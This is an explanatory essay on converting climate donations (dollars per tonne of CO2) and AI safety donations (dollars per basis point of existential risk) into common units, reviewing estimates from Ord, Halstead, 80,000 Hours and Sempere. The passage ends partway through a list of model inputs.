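# Comparing climate and AI safety donations in common units of cost-effectiveness

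## What does it take to put a climate donation and an AI safety donation on one scale?

Philanthropists who want to prevent large harms have to choose between causes such as climate change and AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Donors to these two causes measure cost-effectiveness in different units. Climate donors use dollars per tonne of greenhouse gas averted, while AI safety donors who quantify it use dollars per basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk removed. Many attempts to compare the two come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and much of this work appears in posts and comment threads on the movement's online forum.

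Each measure works well enough for comparing donations within its own cause. If one climate group averts a tonne for $2 and another needs $10, and both numbers are right, the first averts more per dollar. Economists call this kind of comparison cost-effectiveness analysis. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses the term for comparisons between courses of action "reaching the same outcome". A tonne and a basis point are different outcomes, so comparing them requires converting them to a common unit.

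### Tonnes, and what a donor pays for them

A tonne here means a metric tonne of CO2-equivalent. Greenhouse gases differ in strength and in how long they stay in the air, so the IPCC defines CO2-equivalent as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect as the gas in question, on a chosen measure of climate change and over a chosen number of years. It warns that emissions that are equivalent on one measure may not be equivalent on all the others.

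Scientists who study the carbon cycle often measure emissions in tonnes of carbon rather than tonnes of CO2. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) multiplies tonnes of carbon by 3.664 to get tonnes of CO2, a figure many people round to 3.67. Humanity's emissions in 2024 were 11.6 billion tonnes of carbon, or 42.4 billion tonnes of CO2. A price of $100 per tonne of carbon is thus about $27 per tonne of CO2. One commenter on *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, a forum analysis of a fund run by a group that advises its members on giving, had to ask which kind of tonne the author meant. He meant CO2-equivalent, and added a footnote.

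The cost per tonne counts only the philanthropist's dollars. Suppose a group spends $1 million campaigning for a clean-energy law, and the law averts a million tonnes. The cost is $1 per tonne, even if the government and private firms then spend hundreds of millions implementing it. Most of the organisations Giving Green supports work through policy or technology like this, its director Stein (2026) writes in *New Research*. A philanthropic cost per tonne can therefore be far lower than the cost per tonne of a solar subsidy without contradicting it.

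### Existential risk, and how people count it

Existential risk is the probability of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or permanently and drastically reduces it. It includes extinction risk, the probability that no humans survive. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates another part with a hypothetical totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and makes rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of humanity's potential was already lost when the regime made rebellion impossible.

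Definitions of existential risk vary. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum post, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers both annihilation and a permanent, drastic curtailment of potential. It also quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition from 2020, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred to define it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, because potential comes in degrees. If a regime leaves a slight chance of escape, for example, it is hard to say whether the loss is permanent. Greaves surveys the options at length in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. These definitions often cover the same events. For a comparison with climate, the difference between existential and extinction risk probably matters more than the exact wording, since a ruined climate might permanently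 limit civilisation without killing everyone.

One basis point is 0.01 percentage points of absolute probability, or 1 in 10,000. Cutting existential risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. A *relative* cut of 0.01% would lower it from 10% to 9.999%, which is a tenth as much. The Reflective Altruism blog post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gives the ratio between the two cuts as 1/r, where r is the starting risk. The ratio is 10 for a starting risk of 10% and 1,000 for a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, so confusing the two when comparing a large risk with a small one distorts the estimate for the small one far more.

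Some people prefer a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million absolute probability of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. It is convenient for describing the effect of a single career or a modest grant, which in basis points would have several zeros after the decimal point.

The probability of catastrophe also has to be stated for a particular period, and both sides of the comparison have to use the same one. Reflective Altruism distinguishes cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period, from the risk per unit of time, such as a century. Removing one basis point from this century's risk achieves less than removing one from the risk over humanity's whole future, because a catastrophe could still happen in a later century. Ord's figures, which many of these calculations borrow, cover roughly the next hundred years.

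### Expected value and the next dollar

Tonnes averted and basis points of existential risk reduction are both expected values, calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Donors can't directly observe a reduction in existential risk, and few climate donors can observe the tonnes they avert. A $1 million grant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a billion tonnes has an expected yield of a million tonnes, so it costs $1 per expected tonne, although it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of averting nothing. An AI safety project with a 1% chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point has an expected yield of one basis point.

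When the cost per tonne is uncertain, a donor who wants to know the expected tonnes averted by a fixed sum of money needs to convert each possible cost into tonnes per dollar before averaging. Suppose a climate charity has an even chance of averting tonnes at $1 each or at $100 each. A dollar then averts either 1 tonne or 0.01 tonnes, so the expected yield is about 0.5 tonnes per dollar. Averaging the costs first gives $50.50 per tonne, or about 0.02 tonnes per dollar, which is too low by a factor of about 25.

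Donors also need marginal figures, which measthe effect of the next dollar or the next tonne. The average over all past spending can be misleading because a field may have funded its best ideas first. Averages over tonnes can be misleading too. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* gives an example in which warming rises in proportion to cumulative emissions and existential risk rises with the square of warming. A tonne removed at 4°C of warming is then worth twice as much as one removed at 2°C. If total risk is aE², where E is cumulative emissions and a is a constant, the average risk per tonne is aE and the risk from the last tonne is 2aE. Dividing total risk by total emissions would therefore understate the value of averting the last tonne by half.

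### Why anyone wants the conversion

In 2021 Linchuan Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01%). He was thinking of organisations that decide which causes deserve attention, such as the research group Rethink Priorities. They could use an agreed figure to keep or drop a whole cause before evaluating any individual charities.

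His own example used Ord's guesses from *The Precipice* (2020). Let X be the agreed value of reducing existential risk by one basis point. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in 1,000,000, or a hundredth of a basis point, so eliminating it is worth 1% of X. If every realistic way of tackling asteroids costs much more than that, the organisation can rule out asteroid work. Ord put the risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000, or ten basis points, so eliminating it is worth 10X. The organisation can rule out climate work if realistic programmes cost far more than that. A programme that removes a tenth of either risk is worth a tenth as much, so the test also works for ordinary grants.

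Zhang considered only direct effects on existential risk, and allowed that a cause which failed his test might still deserve money for its near-term effects. X is a funding bar, the most a grantmaker is willing to pay per basis point of risk reduction. It is separate from the price per basis point of a particular piece of AI safety work, which the grantmaker funds if that price is below X. The replies gave very different dollar figures for X, but the logic of the test doesn't depend on which is right.

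### Route one: turning tonnes into existential risk

The AI safety donation already comes in basis points, so one way to compare is to convert the climate donation into basis points too:

basis points per dollar = (basis points per tonne) × (tonnes per dollar)

The second factor is the inverse of a figure that climate funds already estimate. The first is harder to estimate. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* calculates it by dividing the total existential risk from climate change by all the greenhouse gas humanity will emit between 2020 and 2100 under current policies. That total has to include indirect risk, which is the existential risk that climate change adds by making other dangers, such as war, more likely.

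The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2 trillion tonnes of emissions add 20 basis points of existential risk through climate change, or 10 basis points per trillion tonnes. A climate charity that averts one tonne per dollar would then remove 10 basis points for $1 trillion, or one basis point for $100 billion. An AI safety programme that removes one basis point for $5 billion would be 20 times as cost-effective. The two would be equally cost-effective if the climate charity averted 20 tonnes per dollar.

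Because the formula multiplies its two factors, an error in either one changes the result by the same proportion. If a tonne is ten times as dangerous as estimated, the climate donation is ten times as good. Multiplying two averages also assumes that the factors are independent, and they may not be. A climate grant might achieve the most in futures where governments would otherwise have done very little. Those futures also have the most warming, so each tonne probably does more harm in them, and multiplying the averages would then underestimate the donation's value.

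Under route one, a climate donation gets credit for saving a life from heat or a harvest from drought only to the extent that doing so changes existential risk. This is one of several value judgments built into the unit.

### Route two: turning both into lives or money

The alternative is to convert both donations into something that people already use to compare unlike things. For climate and lives, the formula in Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* (GHD stands for global health and development) is

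cost per life saved = (cost per tonne) ÷ (deaths per tonne)

The divisor is the mortality cost of carbon, the expected number of deaths from emitting one more tonne. For money, Rethink Priorities use the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of all the modelled harm from one more tonne:

benefit per dollar = (social cost of carbon) ÷ (cost per tonne)

Stein explains this second formula with round numbers. If averting a tonne costs $1 and prevents $200 of damage, each dollar returns $200 of benefit. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving states its funding bar as the same kind of multiple.

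Rethink Priorities built these formulas to compare climate with global health, so a comparison with AI safety also requires converting existential risk into expected deaths. If the catastrophe kills everyone, one basis point of risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for each of 8 billion people, or 800,000 expected deaths. An existential catastrophe that leaves survivors, like the totalitarian regime above, is harder to convert into deaths.

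The two invented donations in route one were a climate charity at $1 per tonne and an AI programme at $5 billion per basis point. If every 10,000 tonnes cause one death, which is also an invented figure, the charity saves a life for $10,000 and the AI programme saves one for $6,250 ($5 billion ÷ 800,000). The AI programme is still more cost-effective, but by a factor of 1.6, compared with 20 in route one.

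Route two converts everything into money. If we value a life at $1 million, each tonne does $100 of harm through deaths. Another $100 for lost crops, flooded property and similar damage brings the social cost of carbon to $200, so the climate charity returns $200 per dollar. The AI programme returns $1 million ÷ $6,250, or $160 per dollar. Climate now ranks first, though neither donation has changed, partly because the climate side includes property damage while the AI side counts only deaths. Anyone using route two has to count the same kinds of harm on both sides.

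If the unit is money, the comparison is closer to what the IPCC calls cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on every effect, good or bad. The IPCC considers such analyses important for climate decisions but says it is hard to add up costs and benefits that fall on different people at different times. Valuing the harm from an AI catastrophe raises the same difficulty, most obviously in deciding whether to count people not yet born.

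### What people make of the exercise

One camp thinks that both donations can be converted to a common unit and that the result favours AI safety. The head of Founders Pledge's climate team, replying to *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, agreed that climate is not the top way to reduce existential risk at the margin. Others accept the arithmetic but find that the size and even the sign of the answer depend on the unit and the assumptions. In Rethink Priorities' models, climate does better against global health when they count uncertain economic damage as well as lives. *More global warming might be good to mitigate the food shocks* raised the possibility that extra warming lowers existential risk, though its author has since dropped the premises. A third group doubts that the exercise means anything, because multiplying guesses produces another guess,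 however precise the result looks.

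## How much does climate change add to existential risk?

To convert tonnes into basis points, a donor needs an estimate of the total existential risk that climate change adds. The two best-known estimates are 1 in 1,000 (10 basis points) and 1 in 100,000 (0.1 basis points). The choice between them changes the value of a climate donation by a factor of 100, whatever the charity's cost per tonne. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Much of the rest comes from disagreement about war, since the researchers mostly agree that heat and hunger alone are very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

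### The published estimates

The higher figure, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, is his personal judgment and covers existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, because he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Anything from about 3 to 30 basis points would fit that order of magnitude. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), Ord drew partly on unpublished research by his former colleague John Halstead into how climate change might directly ruin humanity's prospects.

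Halstead's own figure is lower than Ord's. He helped set up the Founders Pledge climate fund, so he is not hostile to climate work. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023) gives two separate estimates. Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 "over all time". He then modelled the indirect risk of existential catastrophe through war between great powers. His best guess for this risk was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000, which is roughly Ord's central estimate.

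Halstead says there is essentially no literature on many of the considerations in his second model, and that a model can create false precision and anchor its readers. He built it anyway because people who refuse to quantify still make judgments about what matters, and a model at least shows where people disagree.

*Climate change*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on careers that do good, puts the chance of enough warming to cause extinction directly at less than 1 in 1,000,000, and climate change's contribution to other existential risks at roughly 1 in 10,000. An earlier version put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect at 1 in 1,000.

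In both versions, the indirect estimate is the direct estimate times a guessed multiplier. The earlier version allowed the indirect risk to be at most one order of magnitude higher than the direct risk, while the current one allows "a few orders of magnitude". The direct estimate fell by a factor of at least 100, but the multiplier grew from about 10 to about 100, so the indirect estimate fell only tenfold. With the old multiplier, the indirect estimate would now be at most 1 in 100,000, about the same as Halstead's. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum had already objected to the multiplier, with good reason, because a danger that is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself can still make a war much more likely.

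These sources are also not fully independent. Ord used Halstead's research, and Halstead commented on the 80,000 Hours profile, so the three sources' agreement that the risk is below 1% is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Direct routes

Climate change can do damage directly, for example through heatstroke or failed harvests. How bad this could get depends first on how much fossil fuel people can burn. Fossil fuel deposits hold about 18,600 billion tonnes of carbon, but the highest estimate 80,000 Hours found for how much people could ever extract is 2,860 billion tonnes. That is about 10.5 trillion tonnes of CO2, or roughly 250 years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Halstead struggles to think of a plausible future in which people burn all the recoverable fuel, because coal extraction would have to improve greatly while progress in clean energy slowed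 dramatically. If it did happen, he thinks 7°C of warming is most likely, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

Feedbacks could add to this. Burning about 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon would raise atmospheric CO2 to around 2,000 parts per million (ppm), up from 278 before industrialisation. Some models suggest that clouds over the oceans break up at 1,200 or 1,300 ppm, causing another 8°C of warming, though many scientists think the modelling is too simple to be plausible. According to the models Halstead cites, a runaway greenhouse effect, in which evaporating oceans trap ever more heat until the planet resembles Venus, would need at least 3,000 ppm. On these numbers, the worst case could trigger the cloud feedback but not the runaway greenhouse. 80,000 Hours therefore adds the cloud feedback to reach its extreme scenario of about 13°C.

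A world 13°C hotter would be horrific. People can't shed body heat when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, stays above 35°C. Some regions would start to pass that limit at about 7°C of global warming, and at 11 or 12°C the affected areas would include most places where people now live. At 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for around half the year in today's temperate regions. But a large part of the earth's land would remain habitable, and the warming would take decades, which would give people time to move, build and install air conditioning.

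The extent of possible flooding is also limited. If all the polar ice melted, seas would rise by around 80 metres and submerge fifty of the world's major cities, but the vast majority of land would stay above water.

Food is more worrying. Warming of more than 10°C would probably destroy agriculture in India and places with similar climates, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that their best guess for a 13°C world was hundreds of millions of deaths from drought and disrupted farming. The outlook is much better for the warming that now seems likely. Halstead expects food consumption per person to be higher than today even at 4°C, because farm productivity is rising faster than climate change reduces it. He also thinks global agriculture would survive 9.5°C, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, a sympathetic 2025 essay.

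The deep past gives some further reassurance. Global temperatures have been upwards of 17°C higher several times without killing all life on earth. Halstead finds no link between warming and ecological disaster in the last 145 million years, and he attributes the link before then to conditions peculiar to that earlier period. This evidence is limited because most of the earlier warming was much slower than today's, and because we can infer little from the survival of other species about whether billions of people could keep feeding themselves.

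An extinction estimate like 1 in 1,000,000 leaves out the possibility that humanity survives extreme warming but never recovers its potential. Halstead worries that people would be stuck in a greenhouse world for millennia, which would make it much harder to recover if a pandemic or nuclear war brought civilisation down. Survivors would also have to rebuild without the fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution. These possibilities probably matter more than direct extinction.

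### Indirect routes

Climate change could add to existential risk indirectly, by making people more likely to do the final damage to each other. Halstead considers four ways climate change could lead to war between states: disputes over water, economic hardship, civil conflict and mass migration.

Halstead cites a study by Wolf and colleagues that found only one outright war over water in recorded history, between two Mesopotamian cities 4,500 years ago. Between 805 and 1984, states signed more than 3,600 treaties about water. India and Pakistan kept their joint commission on the Indus running through two wars. One reason may be that war costs far more than water. An Israeli military analyst remarked that a week of fighting costs as much as five desalination plants.

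Economic hardship isn't a clear cause of war either. Between 1495 and 1975, the most severe wars came during economic upswings, perhaps because governments could afford them. Migration is harder to judge. Halstead expects most climate-related movement to be short-term and within countries. He roughly estimates that 4°C of warming would increase displacement from conflict and disasters by 10%. 80,000 Hours is more worried about extreme cases, since 6°C of warming could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes.

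That leaves civil conflict, which Halstead considers the most plausible route: climate change damages farming in poor countries, the damage contributes to civil war, and the war draws in other states. The last step has decent evidence behind it. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found that a civil war in one of two countries raises the probability of a militarised dispute between them by 50% to 80%. The evidence that climate change contributes to civil war is more contested. Scholars agree that poverty and weak states have mattered more than climate so far, but disagree strongly about climate's future role.

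The 50% to 80% increase in the chance of a dispute applies only where climate change causes an extra civil war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pairs of countries include one with a civil war, and climate change raises this to 12%. If each civil war raises the chance of a dispute by 65%, disputes become only about 1.2% more common overall. Most disputes stop short of war, and most wars don't involve great powers. The pairs of countries that matter most are also unusual. Halstead finds it difficult to see climate change as an important cause of war between the US and China or the US and Russia. He thinks it could play a larger role between India and Pakistan, or India and China, though other causes still seem much more important to him.

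80,000 Hours describes a vaguer route that may matter as much. Governments need to cooperate to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes, and more migration crises and failed harvests may make that harder. Governments might also try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it, then blame each other for droughts. Nobody has good data on how much any of this would change the probability of a catastrophe.

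### Multiplying through nuclear war

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, showed how he would estimate one of these routes when a forum user challenged his 1 in 10,000 figure. The calculation is

risk added by climate change = (existential risk from nuclear war) × (share of that risk due to climate change)

Hilton put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. For the second factor, he needed the chance that climate change causes a nuclear war, counting only the extent to which it made the war more likely. If a war would have happened anyway over a disputed border, a drought in the same year gets no credit. He thought this share was probably much less than 10%, and tried 1%:

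1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000, or 0.1 basis points

Including the direct risk of nuclear war would add only another tenth to that. The result seemed a bit small to Hilton, but consistent with his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all indirect routes together.

The weak point in his estimate is the share of nuclear risk due to climate change, because he had no data for it. If the share is 10%, nuclear war alone would account for his whole basis point. Reaching Ord's 10 basis points through nuclear war would require climate change to be responsible for all of the nuclear risk, or for 10% of a nuclear risk ten times higher. Ord's estimate therefore looks high if nuclear war is the main concern.

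Climate change would add more to existential risk if it also worsened larger risks. Hilton estimates the existential risk from AI at about 1%, and Ord estimates it at about 10%. If climate change were responsible for 1% of that risk, perhaps because it left governments less able to cooperate, it would add 1 basis point on Hilton's figure and 10 on Ord's. No particular evidence supports a 1% share, and the true share could easily be a hundredth of that. But a small, unmeasured effect on the largest risk can outweigh everything Halstead and Hilton calculated about war.

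### Are the worst cases neglected?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument for taking higher estimates seriously. It argues that researchers have neglected catastrophic outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction, and should study them explicitly, especially for warming above 3°C. It also criticizes recent IPCC reports for concentrating on scenarios below 2°C. Goodwin Gibbins, one of the paper's eleven co-authors, also commented on the 80,000 Hours profile, so there is some exchange between the two camps.

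Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such scenarios deserve study but denied that they were being ignored. They argued that both the IPCC and the public debate already overemphasise catastrophe, notably through RCP8.5, the highest of the standard pathways for future emissions. Kemp's team replied the same month, in *Reply to Burgess et al*, that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". This exchange is mainly about where research should go. It doesn't settle whether the risk is 0.1 basis points or 10, because an understudied scenario can still be very improbable.

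Evidence about likely warming has mostly lowered estimates of the existential risk from climate change. Halstead writes that 4°C once seemed the likely result of current policies, with a more than 10% chance of 6°C. By 2022 he thought 2.7°C was most likely, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well below a 1% chance of 6°C. However, a passage from the body of his report, quoted in the 2025 summary, gives a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C, so these odds are a little uncertain.

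In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from nearly four years after his book, Ord described two changes since he wrote it. Emissions are clearly not following RCP8.5, and are heading somewhere between the two lowest of the four original emissions pathways. The IPCC has also narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming from doubling the CO2 in the air. When he wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the true value was higher. The likely range is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C.

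Ord thought much of the existential risk came from the hottest scenarios, and both changes make those less likely, though the new range also rules out some of the mildest outcomes. He gave no new number, but by his reasoning, his estimate of 1 in 1,000 should now be somewhat lower. The figures from Halstead and the current 80,000 Hours profile already account for the narrower range.

These updates can't rule out an error in the models themselves. If there is a 1% chance that climate scientists have missed something very large, and a 1% chance of extinction if they have, the risk of extinction from such an error is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the level that Halstead struggled to exceed for direct extinction. With the same 1% chance of error, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000 only if the chance of extinction given the error is 1 in 1,000. Several people on the forum doubt that anyone can be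 this confident about a planet warming faster than it has for millions of years.

80,000 Hours answers that unknowns should mostly cancel out, because the IPCC finds it improbable that all its lines of evidence are wrong in the same direction. That argument is reasonable for climate sensitivity, which the IPCC was discussing. It works less well for emissions far beyond the usual range, as 80,000 Hours concedes, and hardly at all for how societies would react. Hilton's better reply is that warming is gradual, so even if the models are badly wrong, people would have decades to notice, cut emissions and adapt. They would have far less time in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

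### Can anyone separate risks by cause?

Other critics object to Halstead and Hilton's method, which is to list the routes from climate change to catastrophe and estimate each one. These critics think collapse is more likely to come from several failures that worsen each other. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a chapter by Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, describes early evidence that radical changes in ecosystems often trigger one another. Societies might fail in the same way.

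One critic of Halstead's report sketched such a cascade on the forum. Farming becomes concentrated in the few regions that coped best with warming, and relies on defences that need constant maintenance. A shock hits one of these regions, money runs out and the defences decay. An engineered pandemic arrives during a major drought, the Indian government falls, and its weakened successor threatens to defend its rivers by any means. China cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra, and someone uses a tactical nuclear weapon. The critic admitted that the story was flawed and incomplete, but thought there were thousands like it.

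The critic wrote this because Halstead had asked for a concrete example of a cascading risk. Halstead had already said that his report discusses climate damage, civil and interstate conflict and economic costs at length, and that his conclusion would hold even if they all acted together. He did not see cascades as a third category, since every effect of climate change is either direct or indirect. He also did not see how climate change would turn a collapse into extinction. He noted that studies tend to put the cost of 4°C of warming at around 5% of global GDP, which he thought was too little to make a large difference to a civilisation's chance of recovering.

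His request for an example was fair. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher should be able to say roughly where the extra probability comes from. The GDP figure is less convincing because, by Halstead's own account, the models behind it leave out tipping points and conflict, which are what the critics are worried about. Hilton's reply to another forum user's scenarios also applies here. He says that such stories need many unlikely things to happen, so each one is very improbable, and that even a large catastrophe usually falls well short of an existential one. He accepts that there may be many such stories. If they didn't overlap, a thousand of them at 1 in 10 million each would add up to his 1 in 10,000.

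A more basic objection is that "the existential risk due to climate change" has no definite size, because risks combine. Suppose there is a 10 basis point chance of a civilisation-destroying war that would happen only if there were both a severe drought and a border dispute. Preventing either one would remove all 10 basis points, so if we credit each cause with the risk that would vanish without it, the two add up to 20 basis points, twice the actual risk. Any table that divides existential risk between climate, nuclear war and AI has to split such cases, and there is no uniquely correct way to do it.

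This matters less to a donor, who wants to know how much total existential risk would fall if there were less warming. That question has an answer in principle, even when the slices don't add up. In the example, preventing the drought lowers total risk by 10 basis points. But the answer depends on what everyone else does. If diplomats settle the border dispute first, preventing the drought doesn't lower the risk at all. The value of AI safety work also depends on other events, and might be higher if governments are too busy with other crises to regulate AI well.

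Gideon Futerman has argued on the forum for more complex ways of assessing risk, but he has given a range for climate change of under 0.01% to 2% (under 1 to 200 basis points). The low end is compatible with Halstead, and the high end is 20 times Ord's figure. The range probably reflects the disagreement better than any single number.

### The estimates in basis points

The figures below are for total risk, so a donor still has to convert them into risk per tonne. They also measure different things over different periods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

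| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Probability | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, current | Extinction, direct | Not stated | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Under 0.01 |
| Halstead | Extinction, direct | All time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Up to about 0.1 |
| Halstead, best guess | Existential, indirect | Not stated | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Hilton, worked example | Existential, through nuclear war only | Not stated | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
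| 80,000 Hours, current | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | Extinction, direct | Not stated | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Halstead, rough ceiling | Existential, indirect | Not stated | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Existential | Next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
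| Futerman | Existential | Not stated | Under 0.01% to 2% | Under 1 to 200 |

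## What does it cost to remove one basis point of existential risk from AI?

Published figures for removing one basis point of existential risk range from about $1 million to well over $100 billion. The range is this wide partly because people use the same unit to answer different questions. Some of the best-known figures aren't about AI.

### Three meanings of one dollar figure

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), the forecaster Nuño Sempere distinguishes three things a dollar figure per basis point can mean: the value of the reduction in risk, the price at which buying it does as much good as giving to global health, and the lowest price at which a donor can buy it. Only the lowest price measures cost-effectiveness, and the other two figures can be very large even when the reduction is cheap.

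Sempere explains the difference with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, through better mental health and productivity. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so he would be foolish to pay $6,000. He suspects that confusing what something is worth with what it should cost has inflated people's valuations of projects that reduce existential risk.

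The value of removing a basis point of risk depends mostly on the value of a life. US government agencies will pay up to about $4 million to save one American. At that rate, saving the whole population is worth roughly $1,300 trillion, and removing one basis point of risk to all of them is worth $130 billion. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* reached a similar figure. He thought a one-percentage-point reduction would pass a government cost-benefit test at any price under $16.5 trillion, or $165 billion per basis point.

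Some economists get more extreme answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which advanced AI brings a continuing risk of extinction that rises with consumption per person. In that scenario, it is worth giving up almost all consumption every year to eliminate the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of GDP, so both results suggest that the world spends far too little, but neither shows how much it would cost to remove the next basis point of risk.

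Sempere uses about $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. Removing one basis point of existential risk prevents 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so AI safety breaks even with global health at $4 billion per basis point (800,000 × $5,000). Counting future people raises the break-even price, perhaps by a great deal.

Short AI timelines would also make AI safety look better compared with global health giving, without making it any cheaper to reduce the risk. A commenter on *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* pointed out that saving a life normally adds about 40 years, but would add only five if everyone dies in five years anyway. Global health giving would then be an eighth as effective.

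### What people have said they would pay

Most of the stated figures come from answers to Linchuan Zhang's 2021 question about how much the effective altruism movement should pay per basis point. Sempere later reviewed what each answer meant. Forum user Khorton answered $3.5 billion, based on the value of saving people now alive. That is $4,375 per life, which makes it a break-even price with global health. Sempere now classifies his own 2021 answer, "upwards of $70B", as a break-even price too. At $5,000 per life, $70 billion would save 14 million people, far more than the 800,000 deaths expected from one basis point of risk, so his figure must include something beyond the lives of people alive today.

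The largest estimate from a major funder is for biosecurity research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb all its money without becoming less cost-effective than global health work, so it chose research that seemed robust and able to absorb very large sums.

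Cotra called the estimate conservative, meaning it probably overstates the cost. The $20 billion is not Open Philanthropy's price for AI safety, because the estimate was for a different cause, and Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. If only present people count, spending at that price doesn't clearly beat global health, because $20 billion divided by 800,000 lives is $25,000 per life, about five times what the best charities need.

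Zhang's own answer of $100 million to $1 billion is closer to a real price, although it covers all existential risks, not just AI. He was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was resilient, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant couldn't wait. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work immediately but thought it deserved research and some seed money, since the movement might have more to spend later. Above $10 billion, he was against funding it, except for unusually clear or large plans.

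Zhang might hope to pay much less than these funding bars, but a bar should still be some guide to prices. If a grantmaker funds the cheapest projects first and stops when the money runs out, the last project it funds costs about as much as the bar. If the bar were far above that cost, good projects would go unfunded for no reason.

Zhang got his range mainly by intuition. He worked backwards from one project, which he declined to name, that people had gone from rejecting to supporting without much new evidence. He then adjusted for his own bias in favour of the project and for how much money he expected the movement to have. In September 2022 he added a warning that the numbers were off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that he worried about people basing large decisions on them. By then he saw more reasons to raise his cost estimate than to lower it. He still wanted funders to be careful,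 because he thought overpaying did more damage than underpaying.

His worry about people copying one another was reasonable. Sempere reports that another forum user, Thomas Kwa, derived prices in an unpublished document by starting from Zhang's estimate. Someone else deliberately worked backward from a conclusion. He assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants for AI safety, was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, then calculated the price this implied. Dividing the $4 billion break-even price by 10 to 100 gives $40 million to $400 million per basis point. That overlaps well with Zhang's range, but the overlap is weak evidence because the calculation uses no information about what any grant achieved.

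### Pricing the whole AI safety field

Sempere tried to do better by estimating the effect of the AI safety community as a whole. He found a whole field easier to think about than one researcher, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe is too small for most people to grasp intuitively. He wrote the analysis for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before it was published in July 2026, so its inputs are older than the publication date suggests.

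His model needs four guesses:

- the community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2% in absolute terms, or 1 to 200 basis points
- it contains 300 to 10,000 people
- each person costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
- the average career in the field has so far lasted 3 to 7 years

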